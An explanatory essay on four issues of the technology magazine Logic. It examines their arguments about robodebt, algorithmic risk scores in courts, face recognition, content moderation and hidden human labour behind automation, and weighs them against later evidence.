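# Logic Magazine's issues on justice, scale, failure and security

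## What was Logic, and what did these four issues set out to do?

Logic was a small print magazine about technology, based in San Francisco. Its first issue came out in early 2017, soon after Donald Trump became president, and it has been called Logic(s) since 2023. Every issue had a theme. Four of them, "Justice" (December 2017), "Scale" (April 2018), "Failure" (August 2018) and "Security" (2020), dealt with biased algorithms, automated decisions by the state, surveillance, and the people who decide what stays up on social media. All four came out before chatbots built on large language models reached the public, so the algorithms they discuss are scoring systems, face recognition, search engines and social media feeds.

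A *platform* is a company's online service through which other people publish, search, trade or work, such as Google Search or Facebook. *Algorithmic bias* is a pattern of errors or outcomes in a computer system that disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. *Automated decision-making* is the use of software to make or steer decisions about people, such as who owes the state money or who waits for trial in jail. A *structural critique* explains a harm by ownership, profit, law and public policy rather than by individual prejudice or technical error. Suppose a face recognition system misidentifies black people more often than white people. Someone might blame the engineers' attitudes, or a shortage of black faces in the photographs they used to build it. A structural critic would ask why a police force could buy the system when no law required anyone to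 test it. These explanations can all be true at once, and much of the argument over Logic's claims is about which of them matters most.

### The complaint about technology journalism

Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff, Moira Weigel and the designer Xiaowei Wang founded the magazine. Fingal, Hartsock and Tarnoff came from technology, while Weigel was finishing a doctorate at Yale and had just published a book on the invention of dating. The founders paid for the first issue from their savings and printed 500 copies, according to Harvard Magazine's March 2017 profile, *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions*. More than 60 percent of that issue's costs went to writers, which Fingal described as a political choice in an industry that often expects people to write for exposure.

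In their founding letter, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues recalled deciding in 2016, before Trump's victory, to start a magazine because the mainstream conversation about technology disappointed them. The election then made them wonder why anyone should read about anything but Trump. They answered that Trump was "a creature of technology" because automation had dislocated the workers who became his base and social media had spread his rhetoric. The letter gives no evidence for either claim and reads more as a statement of mood than an analysis.

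Logic's opening editorial, *Disruption*, calls most technology writing "shallow and pointless" and traces the problem to how journalism works. Communications teams hand reporters charming anecdotes about company founders. The reporters are overworked, underpaid and due to file by the end of the day. Their editors need something that people will share, so every story turns heroic or heinous. "It's nobody's fault; everyone is just doing their job." This is already a brief structural critique of journalism, and the questions that follow set the agenda for later issues: how the tools work, who finances and builds them, and "Whom do they enrich, and whom do they impoverish?"

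Weigel later told the journalist Sarah Leonard, in *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, that the founders had seen a gap between TechCrunch, a news site for start-ups, and Jonathan Franzen, the novelist and critic of the internet. They wanted to reach academics, activists, artists and rank-and-file tech workers. Weigel said that press coverage before 2016 could give the impression that Silicon Valley had about five people in it.

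The magazine planned three issues a year, according to its directory entry, CLMP's *Logic Magazine*. It mixed long essays with interviews, short pieces and art. The editors named the sections after software: interviews were "chatlogs" and short pieces "patches". Some interviews were anonymous so that people inside companies could talk, including a four-part conversation with an unnamed data scientist in the first issue. When a Harvard law professor ignored several recruiting emails, Weigel sat in on a seminar and made the request in front of the class, according to The Stanford Daily's *Be shameless* (2021).

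### The four issues

*Justice*, Logic's third issue, was dated 1 December 2017. The editors asked whose lives technology makes better and whose it makes worse, and how new tools change the idea and practice of justice, "criminal, social, environmental, and racial". Judging by their titles and taglines, only about five of the fifteen pieces concern algorithms; they cover search engines, welfare debts, criminal sentencing and face recognition. In another piece, a former inmate of San Quentin prison talks about learning to code there, and a report from Chattanooga, Tennessee, describes the city's publicly owned broadband network. Others cover futuristic guns, people who have fled connected technology, and indigenous communities that use mapping to press their claims to land.

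Logic's *Scale* (2018), released on 1 April, covers a still wider range of subjects. The editors wanted to know why scale matters so much to the technology industry and how anyone can "govern, mobilize, moderate, democratize" at that size. Tarleton Gillespie examines content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform removes, restricts or leaves up. K. Sabeel Rahman analyzes technology monopolies, and Kim-Mai Cutler traces the history of venture capital, the investment money behind start-ups. Shorter pieces deal with gerrymandering, open-source farming and how small languages fare on smartphones, and one interview is about mining in outer space.

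Logic's fifth issue, *Failure*, followed on 1 August 2018. Its theme was "how technology fails us—and how we fail technology", and the editors took failure to include bankrupt start-ups and lost investments as well as broken machines. Astra Taylor wrote on automation that still depends on people, Mar Hicks on how sexism helped destroy the British computer industry, Ashley Shew on technology and disabled bodies, and Bermet Zhumakadyr kyzy on the use of data to help rig an election in Kyrgyzstan. The printed book also has four interviews, including one with an anonymous engineer. Eight of the seventeen contributors in its biographical notes were academics or doctoral students, and several others built software for a living. This was roughly the mixture of insiders and outsiders that the founders had promised.

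"Security", issue ten, came out in 2020, after a gap of nearly two years. The editors wrote its editorial, *Meditations in an Emergency*, from home in the early weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. They were watching "hockey-stick growth" in sickness and death, a start-up phrase for a sudden steep rise. Lies were spreading on networks that could have been used to track cases. The editors said the issue would explore how security and insecurity arise together as digital technologies enter new parts of life.

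*Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, treats that theme most fully. It starts with an August 2019 lecture in which Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, showed fellow specialists a triangle. The small tip stood for information security, or keeping intruders out of systems, and the broad base stood for what Stamos called *abuse*, "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". For example, someone can stalk a former partner through a social network without breaking into any system. The triangle is an experienced insider's sketch rather than a measurement, but the distinction is useful because it separates harms that a software patch can stop from harms that arise when the software works as designed.

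Goerzen and Coleman then ask how the profession came to define security so narrowly. In the 1990s, software companies dismissed the flaws that hackers reported as theoretical. Hackers responded by publishing the flaws and releasing tools such as Back Orifice, which let even an amateur control a Windows computer remotely. The companies gave in and hired many of them, and security became the trade of protecting machines and networks. Goerzen and Coleman infer that outsiders willing to confront companies could broaden the meaning of security again. The precedent is real, but the analogy is imperfect because fixing abuse may require a company to give up a feature that earns money, whereas it can fix a software flaw and keep its product.

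### "Flying Blind" and "Project Runway"

*Flying Blind* (2017), the editorial of Logic's "Justice" issue, comes closest to stating the magazine's doctrine on technology and harm. The editors recall that since the 1990s the media and most politicians had promised that the internet would bring endless growth, open government and happier people. Within about a year, the talk had turned to Nazis, bots, trolls and fake news. They reject both attitudes: "Worshipping the internet was always absurd. Demonizing it is equally misguided." In support they quote the sociologist Angèle Christin, who warns in the same issue against reversing Silicon Valley's creed and concluding that technology can solve nothing.

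In place of both attitudes, the editors argue that technology produces neither justice nor injustice automatically; outcomes "depend on who owns the machines, and how they're engineered". They grant that justice "may have a technical component" but insist that "injustice has no purely technical solution". They play on the carpentry in the language of justice: "fair" once meant beautiful, the root of "justice" means straight, and printers still justify margins. Such language makes it tempting to treat an unjust society as a badly built object that a clever engineer could straighten. An engineer wants to make things that work, and the editors reply that one has to ask what a thing works for, and for whom.

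In the last part of the editorial, the editors argue that democracy requires people to be able to watch those in power and to make themselves seen. Several of the issue's articles are about who sees whom, including how police use software to look at black faces and how indigenous groups use drones to make governments look at their land. The editors also attack calling an injustice natural, which they think people do when they benefit from a situation or feel helpless to change it. They end by saying that the measures companies use to judge their products, such as clicks, downloads and conversions, "all, in the end, roll up to profit", and ask what would happen if builders optimised for something else.

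In their central claim, the editors name two causes, ownership and engineering, but never say how they are related. If engineering matters independently, a better-built system can do less harm under the same owner, and technical work on algorithmic bias is worth funding. Such work will be mostly cosmetic if owners' aims determine how engineers build. The editors lean towards the second view in their remarks on profit, but they don't argue for it in the editorial, so the evidence would have to come from the articles.

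"Owns" is also a vague word here. Among the technologies that punish people, the editors list "robo-debt software". Robodebt was an Australian government policy, begun in 2016, of using software to claim back alleged welfare overpayments. To cover such a case, ownership has to mean something like control, along with the law and budget under which the controller acts. That broader version is more defensible and also harder to refute, since nearly any harm has some law or budget behind it. The magazine also did not hold to one kind of explanation. The tagline of the "Justice" article on face recognition, "White coders are embedding their own biases", puts the fault in individuals.

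"Project Runway", the editorial of the "Failure" issue, has the tagline "How to build a better failure". The issue starts from breakdown, while "Flying Blind" starts from justice and considers whom a machine works for. The statement of theme connects the two issues with the line "technical and financial successes breed social and ecological failures", meaning that a machine can work while the harm falls on somebody else.

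The anthropologist Dean Chahim examines such a case, one that doesn't involve computers, in the print edition of Logic's *Failure*. In 1951 a flood covered half of Mexico City and paralysed it for ten days. The city had pumped out so much groundwater that it was sinking, and its great drainage canal was losing the slope it needed to drain. Engineers responded by moving wells away from the centre and digging deep tunnels, whose first phase opened in 1975. The centre hasn't flooded on that scale since. But the tunnels carry off water that could have refilled the aquifer, and the ground now sinks at the edges of the city, where the wells went and where many poor people live. Sewers there tilt or break. More than a million poor residents lack adequate water service. When storms overload the system, engineers choose which floodgates to shut, generally those in poorer districts.

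Chahim concludes that engineering transforms problems and shifts them onto other people. The essay shows that whether Mexico City's tunnels worked depends on the neighbourhood. It doesn't show that the city would have done better without them, since it doesn't estimate what fifty more years of floods in the centre would have cost. Like Robodebt, the tunnels were a public undertaking, although Chahim adds that property developers gained from them.

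### What became of the magazine

Logic relied on enthusiasm for about six years. In December 2022, J. Khadijah Abdurahman and Xiaowei Wang (2022) wrote in *Logic(s)* that the core team was mostly unpaid and close to burnout, and that subscriptions were the only revenue. They took over the following month, with plans for what they called the first queer Black and Asian tech magazine. They said they shared the founders' commitment to "an anti-capitalist framework". Weigel had described the magazine less firmly, telling Leonard that it had a common set of questions but no line to push. Abdurahman and Wang also wrote that critics of technology had to stop throwing words like "capitalism" and "white supremacy" onto a story "like garnish". They thought journalists still neglected automated decision-making in public services, such as software that determines who gets Medicaid, the American health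 insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The relaunch brought institutional money for the first time. Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine*, a project page from the Columbia University institute that became the magazine's partner in 2023, describes three years of administrative and other support, meant to make the magazine self-sustaining, and funding from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder. The four issues on justice, scale, failure and security came out before this, when readers funded the magazine. The first relaunched issue, Logic(s)'s *supa dupa skies*, appeared in September 2023 under new editors. Its stated goal of "detonating the bleak uniformity of tech journalism" continued the magazine's founding complaint.

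It is doubtful whether the magazine is still publishing in 2026. The most recent issue on Incite's list is "Out of Place", from December 2024, and Incite now marks the project as completed, with the dates 2023–2025. The magazine's shop, Logic(s)'s *Products*, was still selling back issues in mid-2026 and described the magazine as one that "publishes twice per year", but that description may be out of date.

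There is little evidence of who read the four issues. The Stanford Daily credited Logic with "a large readership" in 2021 but gave no number, and the only firm print-run figure is 500 copies, for the first issue. For a course at the City University of New York in spring 2020, a participant wrote up the "Justice" interview on search engines in CUNY Graduate Center's *"Engine Failure" and "Pedagogy and the Logic of Platforms"*, and asked the class how anyone would persuade people to leave Google for a non-commercial search engine. Notre Dame's *Hacking Security* is an entry for Goerzen and Coleman's essay in a collection of ethics teaching materials. These two teaching uses show that the pieces reached people beyond the magazine's subscribers, but not whether the magazine changed what companies or governments did.

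## What did the issues say about algorithms in welfare, courts and policing?

Three articles in the "Justice" issue are about software that officials use on people who have little chance to refuse it. "Austerity is an Algorithm" covers welfare debts in Australia, "The Mistrials of Algorithmic Sentencing" covers American courts, and "White Code, Black Faces" covers face recognition. They came out in December 2017, so they can now be checked against nearly nine years of evidence.

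### Robodebt

Logic summed up its robodebt article this way: "What happens when austerity is automated by software? Horrible things." In the author's account, robodebt automated a contempt for people on benefits that politicians and newspapers had long held. Australians tend to think of class divisions as a foreign problem, the author argues, yet they enjoy mocking "dole bludgers" and worry about welfare dependency even when it is historically low. In June 2017 the government named the ten suburbs with the most recipients who had missed appointments or broken other conditions, and a tabloid called them "bludger hotspots".

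Australia pays benefits by the fortnight and cuts them in fortnights when the recipient earns money, but the tax office had annual income figures from employers. Robodebt's software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Administrative Law Matters' *Artificial Administration in Action* points out that this moved the work of checking from the department to recipients, some of whom had to find proof of earnings from as far back as 2010. If they couldn't, the software relied on the average and the department claimed a debt.

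An example from Overland's *Robo-debt*, an article in an Australian magazine, shows how this went wrong. Someone earns $5,200 in two fortnights and nothing for the rest of the year. That person should lose two full benefit payments, or about $1,118. The software instead assumes an income of $200 in every fortnight, which by Overland's figures takes $95 off each payment:

- Benefits lost under averaging: $95 × 26 = $2,470
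- Benefits the person should have lost: $1,118
- False debt: $2,470 − $1,118 = $1,352

The error arises because a benefit payment can't fall below zero. Once wages have reduced a fortnight's payment to zero, further wages in that fortnight have no effect on it. Averaging moves those wages into fortnights when the person had no work and was entitled to the full amount. The method is reliable only for people with a steady income, and many people on benefits move in and out of casual jobs.

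Logic was right about robodebt early, and so were other critics. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government kept it going until November 2019. The fullest figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, in which a Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), dates the start to about July 2015 rather than 2016. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

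The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how this had happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement on the day the report came out, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its verdict that robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Beach quotes at length from the inquiry's chronology, which is more damning than the arithmetic. In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers were told in a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a proposal in which they left out averaging, said that no legislation was necessary, and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved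 the scheme. The minister, Scott Morrison, had recently said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected the budget package that included robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from robodebt.

This strongly supports Logic's article. The hostility towards claimants and the savings target came before the software. Better engineering could still have helped, because the same government would have produced far fewer false debts with real fortnightly wage records. But the people in charge had been warned about the flaw in averaging before they started, and they used it anyway.

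The word "algorithm" in the article's title may overstate how sophisticated the software was, since a clerk could have done the same division by hand. Automation mattered because it let the department repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times without anyone looking at a payslip. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Most of the other recommendations concern legal advice, the treatment of claimants and oversight of the public service.

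The government paid about $112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement. The inquiry later released documents that gave claimants grounds to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled that claim before any court tried it, and Beach approved a further $475 million in June 2026. According to the broadcaster SBS, about 125,000 registered claimants will share that sum. This is roughly $3,800 each before a litigation funder takes its $35 million.

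Claimants who repaid false debts can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Others can get $1,000 if they show that the debt claim harmed them, and anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual ones from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's information page *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will therefore have waited more than ten years.

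### Risk scores in court

Angèle Christin, the sociologist whom the editors quoted in "Flying Blind", wrote the article on sentencing. Logic billed it as an investigation into how technology is "rewiring American courts". The technology is the *risk-assessment tool*, which statistically estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Typically, a court or probation officer enters facts such as the defendant's age and past convictions. The tool weighs them based on what happened to earlier defendants and returns a number or a category. The officer passes this to a judge, who can usually ignore it.

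Reformers had a decent reason to want these scores. Under cash bail, defendants who can't pay wait in jail, and a score gives judges another basis for deciding whom to release. According to The Appeal, a news site about criminal justice, nearly every American state and the federal system have adopted some form of risk assessment. Some jurisdictions also use the scores in sentencing and parole. Critics say bias can enter when someone designs the tool, when a court adopts it and when a judge applies it.

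The best-known dispute concerns a tool called COMPAS, which Christin discusses in The Human Show's *Episode 32*, a podcast interview. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black people were about twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both statements can be true, as an invented example with 100 people in each of two groups shows:

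| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 60 people, 36 reoffend | 20 people, 12 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 40 people, 8 reoffend | 80 people, 16 reoffend |
| People who don't reoffend | 56 | 72 |
| Share of those with a high-risk label | 24 of 56 (43%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

The labels are equally reliable in both groups, since 60 percent of "high-risk" people and 20 percent of "low-risk" people reoffend. Yet people who don't reoffend are almost four times as likely to be labeled "high-risk" if they are in Group A. This happens because the groups have different overall rates of reoffending. While that difference lasts, no software can make the labels equally reliable and also wrongly label people "high-risk" at the same rate in both groups, unless its predictions are perfect, so someone has to choose between these two standards of fairness. In this case, the editorial's claim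 that injustice has no purely technical solution is close to a mathematical fact. The recorded rates of reoffending are also suspect, because they usually count arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police look.

It is much less clear that the scores have rewired the courts, which would mean that judges decide differently because of them. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in 2020, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study based on interviews with judges and other court officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool's recommendations. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found more of an effect in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to felony defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that people reoffended less as a result. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary of the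 Pennsylvania study that judges who depart from a tool's recommendations limit both its possible harms and its possible benefits.

Research as of 2026 suggests that these tools have a modest effect or none on bail and sentencing decisions. That conclusion is provisional, because researchers have studied how well the scores predict more thoroughly than how judges use them. An average can also hide differences between judges, since a score that most judges ignore may still decide the case for a judge who trusts it.

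The resistance has several explanations. Christin's fieldwork, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes, found that prosecutors and judges felt threatened by a pretrial tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) looks at judges' concern for their legitimacy. A score that seems objective can misrepresent the risk, and a judge who relies on a bad score may lose standing. In Pennsylvania the reasons were more mundane. The state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, judges were poorly informed about it, and counties had their own habits about pre-sentence reports.

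All this weakens the fear that software will take over from judges. It also weakens the case for the tools, because a state that buys a score instead of reforming bail or sentencing may end up with no reform and a score that nobody reads.

### Face recognition

"White Code, Black Faces" makes the most personal accusation of the three. In its tagline, Logic blames white coders' biases and calls the results for black people "catastrophic". Two years later, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, including Microsoft and Intel. Findley reports in *Why Racial Bias is Prevalent in Facial Recognition Technology* that many of them got black and East Asian faces wrong at 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces. Most were also substantially worse at identifying black women than any other group.

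The practical effect of these ratios depends on the underlying error rate. If an algorithm wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of white faces, a hundredfold gap means it wrongly matches one in 100 pairs of black faces, which would be disastrous in a police search. If it wrongly matches one in ten million pairs of white faces, the same gap means it wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of black faces. The figures also describe software from 2019 and shouldn't be read as the error rates of products on sale in 2026. But they do show that the disparity Logic described was real and widespread shortly after the article came out.

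The institute measured errors, not their causes, so its test doesn't establish that the coders' own biases were responsible. Some algorithms developed in Asia lacked the large gap in errors between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the photographs used in development matter a lot. A defender of the article could reply that developers choose those photographs, and that a team of white engineers may not notice who is missing. That is plausible, but such an oversight needn't involve prejudice, and a company could correct it by collecting more photographs and testing on them.

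Better accuracy would not answer the main objection to police use of face recognition either. Harvard Science Policy's *Racial Discrimination in Face Recognition Technology* describes the "lantern laws" of eighteenth-century New York, which required enslaved people to carry lanterns after dark so that others could see them. Advocates fear that police could use even a perfectly unbiased algorithm for similar purposes against black people, undocumented immigrants or Muslims.

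Police databases can also expose black people to more false matches even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. Police arrest black Americans more often for minor crimes, so black faces are overrepresented in mugshot databases. If black people make up 20 percent of a city but 40 percent of its mugshots, and false matches fall evenly across the database, black residents will receive 40 percent of them. Each black resident then runs more than two and a half times the risk of any other resident. The police could even out the risk by searching everybody's driving licence photographs instead, but then anyone in the city could be falsely matched.

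Accuracy still matters to people whom the police would otherwise arrest by mistake. Cutting false matches by 99 percent would spare most of them, even if the remaining errors were distributed just as unequally. That would be a partial remedy, and it would not settle whether the police should be running the search at all.

"White Code, Black Faces" fits badly with the structural critique in the rest of the issue, because if the problem is white coders, a company can hire different coders and keep selling to the police. The robodebt article's argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the programmers thought of the poor.

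### Monitoring outside and inside prison

The "Justice" issue also covers surveillance as punishment. "The World is a Prison" is about electronic monitoring, which usually means an ankle bracelet that reports the wearer's location, together with a curfew or a list of permitted places. In its summary, Logic writes that monitoring "keeps people out of prison, while finding new ways to punish them".

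The effect of a monitoring bracelet depends on what the court would have done without it. Monitoring at home is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise be in a cell, but it is a new restriction for someone a judge would otherwise have released without conditions, and breaking a curfew can lead to jail. To know whether monitoring reduces punishment overall, reformers need to find out how many wearers belong to each group.

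Police can also draw on information about people under supervision. One Los Angeles officer told the sociologist Sarah Brayne that a mapping system from Palantir, a data-analysis company, could pick out the parolees in an area who were known for stealing cars and show their jobs, their tattoos and whom they were staying with. The officer added that some of them wore ankle bracelets, for which the police had a separate GPS tracker. Police can thus routinely get leads from conditions that a court or parole board imposes on individuals.

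"Hacking the Carceral State" considers technology inside prison and gives the issue's most concrete account of who pays for it. GTL, a prison communications company, paid to install the network for its tablets and gave most prisoners the devices free, though those in Pennsylvania paid $147. It then charged prisoners and their families to use them. Subscriptions ran from 99 cents a day to $25 a month, a text-only email cost 25 cents, and a message with video cost $1. Martin Horn, who had run the prison systems of Pennsylvania and New York City, said the political reason was that "the public doesn't want to pay."

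The article also covers a campaign to use the tablets to fight mass incarceration, so it doesn't treat the device itself as the injustice. A prisoner may well be better off with an expensive email service than with none. But the prison controls the only way of reaching home, and a family that dislikes the price can't switch to another provider.

The "Security" issue also covers surveillance by governments that buy tools to break into people's devices. Goerzen and Coleman describe how Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, came to suspect private security companies of selling such tools to governments that abused human rights. A hacker known as Phineas Fisher then broke into some of those companies and leaked their documents and source code. The skills that protect computers can also be used to break into a dissident's, and more reliable hacking tools make dissidents less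 safe.

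## What did the issues reveal about the people behind automated systems?

Robodebt left welfare claimants to do the department's checking without pay. Two 2018 essays in Logic described similar hidden work elsewhere. Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote about the people who moderate social media, and the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor argued that much so-called automation is people working out of sight.

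### How moderation became an industry

According to Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, every platform has to moderate to protect users from one another, remove illegal or vile material, and look presentable to newcomers and advertisers. Early online forums could manage this because members knew the person who ran the site and regulars knew each other, so they could argue over a hard case and change the rules together.

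Facebook began similarly. Its first users were students at a few elite universities, and Harvard student volunteers handled complaints until the backlog reached the tens of thousands. The company made its first permanent hire for moderation in late 2005, almost eighteen months after launching. By 2009, 150 of its 850 employees were moderating, in California and Dublin. That arrangement also became unworkable as Facebook kept growing.

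Gillespie describes a system with three workforces. A small policy team inside the company writes the rules and settles the hardest cases. A much larger group of workers makes the first decision on each complaint, often within seconds. Platforms mostly hire them through outsourcing firms such as Accenture and TaskUs, or through piecework sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Users supply the complaints by flagging posts. They are unpaid, and they often know the local language and customs better than anyone at head office.

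Mistakes arise where these groups hand work to each other. A user appalled by a video has to pick a category from a menu, and the moderator receives the category and a time code. The policy team has to turn public guidelines into instructions that a stranger can apply quickly. The platform also usually removes a post's context before a moderator sees it, so an insult and a victim's quotation of it may look alike. Gillespie thinks much of what users and journalists take for hypocrisy comes from these handovers. That is plausible, but it doesn't excuse the companies, which decide how many seconds a moderator gets for each complaint.

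The essay's main claim is that size changes the kind of problem platforms face, not only the amount. Nobody can check hundreds of millions of posts before they appear, so platforms publish first and filter afterwards. Anything can reach an audience before a moderator acts, as the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings did. A platform with a billion users also has no single community whose standards could settle a dispute. And moderators stop meeting unusual cases. Gillespie quotes a Facebook policy manager as saying that "everything you could possibly imagine happens every week". A ruling on one photograph in effect becomes a rule for hundreds like it, and the discretion that worked in a small forum starts to look like favouritism.

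### What 99.999 percent leaves over

Gillespie opens with figures from Del Harvey, who was Twitter's head of trust and safety. Harvey said in 2014 that a one-in-a-million event happened 500 times a day on Twitter, which implies 500 million tweets a day. Harvey then asked listeners to suppose that 99.999 percent of them posed no risk to anyone:

- Risky tweets per day: 500,000,000 × 0.00001 = 5,000
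- Risky tweets per month: 5,000 × 30 = 150,000

A modest team could read 5,000 tweets a day if it knew which ones to read. Gillespie doesn't work through what happens when software searches for the risky tweets, so this table uses an invented filter that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

| | Tweets per day | Flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5,000 | 4,950 |
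| Harmless | 499,995,000 | about 5,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten seconds each, checking them all would take nearly 14,000 hours a day, or about 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If no one checks them, the platform can either delete five million innocent tweets a day or ignore the alarms. Real products of the time were worse than this invented filter. In 2015, Twitter bought a company that promised to spot pornography and gore with 99 percent accuracy and a false positive rate of 7 percent. At that rate, half a billion harmless images would set off 35 million false alarms.

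Most of the tweets the filter flags are harmless because risky tweets are so rare. If 1 percent of tweets were spam, about half of the tweets the same filter flagged would be spam. A filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless tweet in 100,000 would also be right about half of the tweets it flagged, even with just 5,000 risky tweets to find. The arithmetic shows why platforms in 2018 needed so many people, but it doesn't rule out better software.

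Gillespie also argues that, even with lower error rates, moderators' judgments about meaning and offence "should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be". Users dodge filters, context changes what a post means, and standards keep shifting. It also matters who bears the errors. A filter that occasionally mistakes a baby photo for pornography is a nuisance, but treating black skin differently from white skin is algorithmic bias.

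People have to define harassment before they can build software to detect it or measure how accurate that software is. The "Scale" issue has an interview with Caroline Sinders, a design researcher, on how to define harassment and stop it. Sinders was on the Wikimedia Foundation's anti-harassment team and had worked on a prototype machine-learning system to reduce online abuse, according to The Creative Independent's *Caroline Sinders on how talking to people improves your work*. One rude reply is probably not harassment, but fifty from strangers within an hour may be, and a filter that scored each message separately could let all fifty through.

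### Fauxtomation

*The Automation Charade* (Taylor, 2018) starts with the American fast food workers who went on strike for higher wages in 2013. A conservative think tank responded with a full-page newspaper advertisement warning that a $15 minimum wage would bring in machines. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's, later announced that the warning had come true because the chain was installing touchscreen kiosks across the country. Taylor saw very little automation in the company's promotional video, which showed customers entering their own orders while employees stood by and carried meals to tables.

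Taylor calls this *fauxtomation*, work that a company presents as automated although people still do it, often unseen or unpaid. The kiosk is not the best example, because a customer who taps in an order may do hardly more than one who says it aloud, so the machine arguably did remove some work. Knowing that a customer rather than a robot took over the till also doesn't help a cashier who loses a job. But Taylor accepts that such changes destroy jobs and cut pay, and objects to employers using the word "automation" to make a decision about wages look inevitable.

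The argument draws on socialist feminism, which holds that capitalism depends on work it doesn't pay for and often doesn't recognise as work. Taylor cites Ruth Cowan's history of household technology, *More Work for Mother*. Electric irons and vacuum cleaners made individual tasks easier, but Cowan found that they also raised standards of cleanliness and added to the chores of the women who owned them. In Taylor's view, fauxtomation reinforces the belief that unpaid work has no value and gets people used to the idea that nobody will need them.

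That idea suits employers, who can tell underpaid staff that something else would do the job for free. It is also popular well beyond fast food. *Automation Is a Myth*, a later book on the subject, opens with a speaker telling an elite audience that people once struggled against exploitation but in this century will have to struggle "against irrelevance." In a University of Chicago thesis that quotes Taylor, Gonzalez gives a much older example of concealed work. At Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's house, enslaved cooks prepared food below the dining room, and a pulley system brought it up as if by magic.

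Content moderation fits the term far better than kiosks do, because users credited software with work that people were doing. Taylor's essay draws on *The Moderators*, a 2017 documentary by Adrian Chen and Ciarán Cassidy, and puts the number of moderators in the hundreds of thousands, many of them in the Philippines and India. They look at beheadings, rapes and animal torture so that other people don't have to. Chen thought they outnumbered the official employees of Facebook or Google.

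Sarah T. Roberts, whom Logic interviewed alongside Safiya Noble in "Justice", did the most detailed early research on content moderators and named their job "commercial content moderation". For the book *Behind the Screen* (2019), Roberts interviewed moderators in Silicon Valley, the Philippines and elsewhere. Many were contractors with lower pay and fewer benefits than the platform's own staff, even when they worked at the same site. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from talking about the job, and some kept their distress from their families. Moderators also had to protect the company's brand, so commercial interests affected what they took down. The interviews show how companies kept the work out of view, though they can't show how many moderators it harms.

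### What supply-chain software leaves out

Miriam Posner's "See No Evil", in the "Scale" issue, is about people whom even the companies that depend on them may be unable to identify. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *We've chosen scale*, Posner recalls a 2014 Guardian report that Burmese migrants were working as slaves on shrimp boats off Thailand. A seafood importer described the supply chain as "quite cloudy". Posner was struck that the importer spoke of slavery as if it were weather, something that happens to a supply chain without anyone causing it.

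In a later academic article, *Breakpoints and Black Boxes*, Posner explains how supply chains become opaque. The German company SAP makes the most widely used software for managing supply chains, which divides the job into components. One planner forecasts demand and passes the figures to another, who schedules production, and so on down to the factory floor. Outside a company's own plants, each supplier needs to know only the businesses it buys from and sells to. If a small workshop closes or its workers strike, those businesses can replace it without telling anyone else. SAP's overview screen, the Supply Chain Cockpit, looks like a live map but shows a forecast. A company can therefore time its deliveries precisely and still truthfully say it doesn't know who made its goods.

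Posner doesn't regard this ignorance as an accident. In "See No Evil", Posner cites the anthropologist Anna Tsing's observation that Walmart insists on perfect control over price and delivery times while declining to know about labour practices, and concludes that SAP's software "simply cannot absorb information about labor practices too far down the chain". Northeastern University Library's *See No Evil*, a short summary for students, goes further and calls it impossible to ensure fair labour practices under such a design. That is too strong, because a buyer could use fewer suppliers, keep them for longer and send inspectors, although it would lose some of the speed and flexibility that it bought the software for.

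### What AI has taken over since

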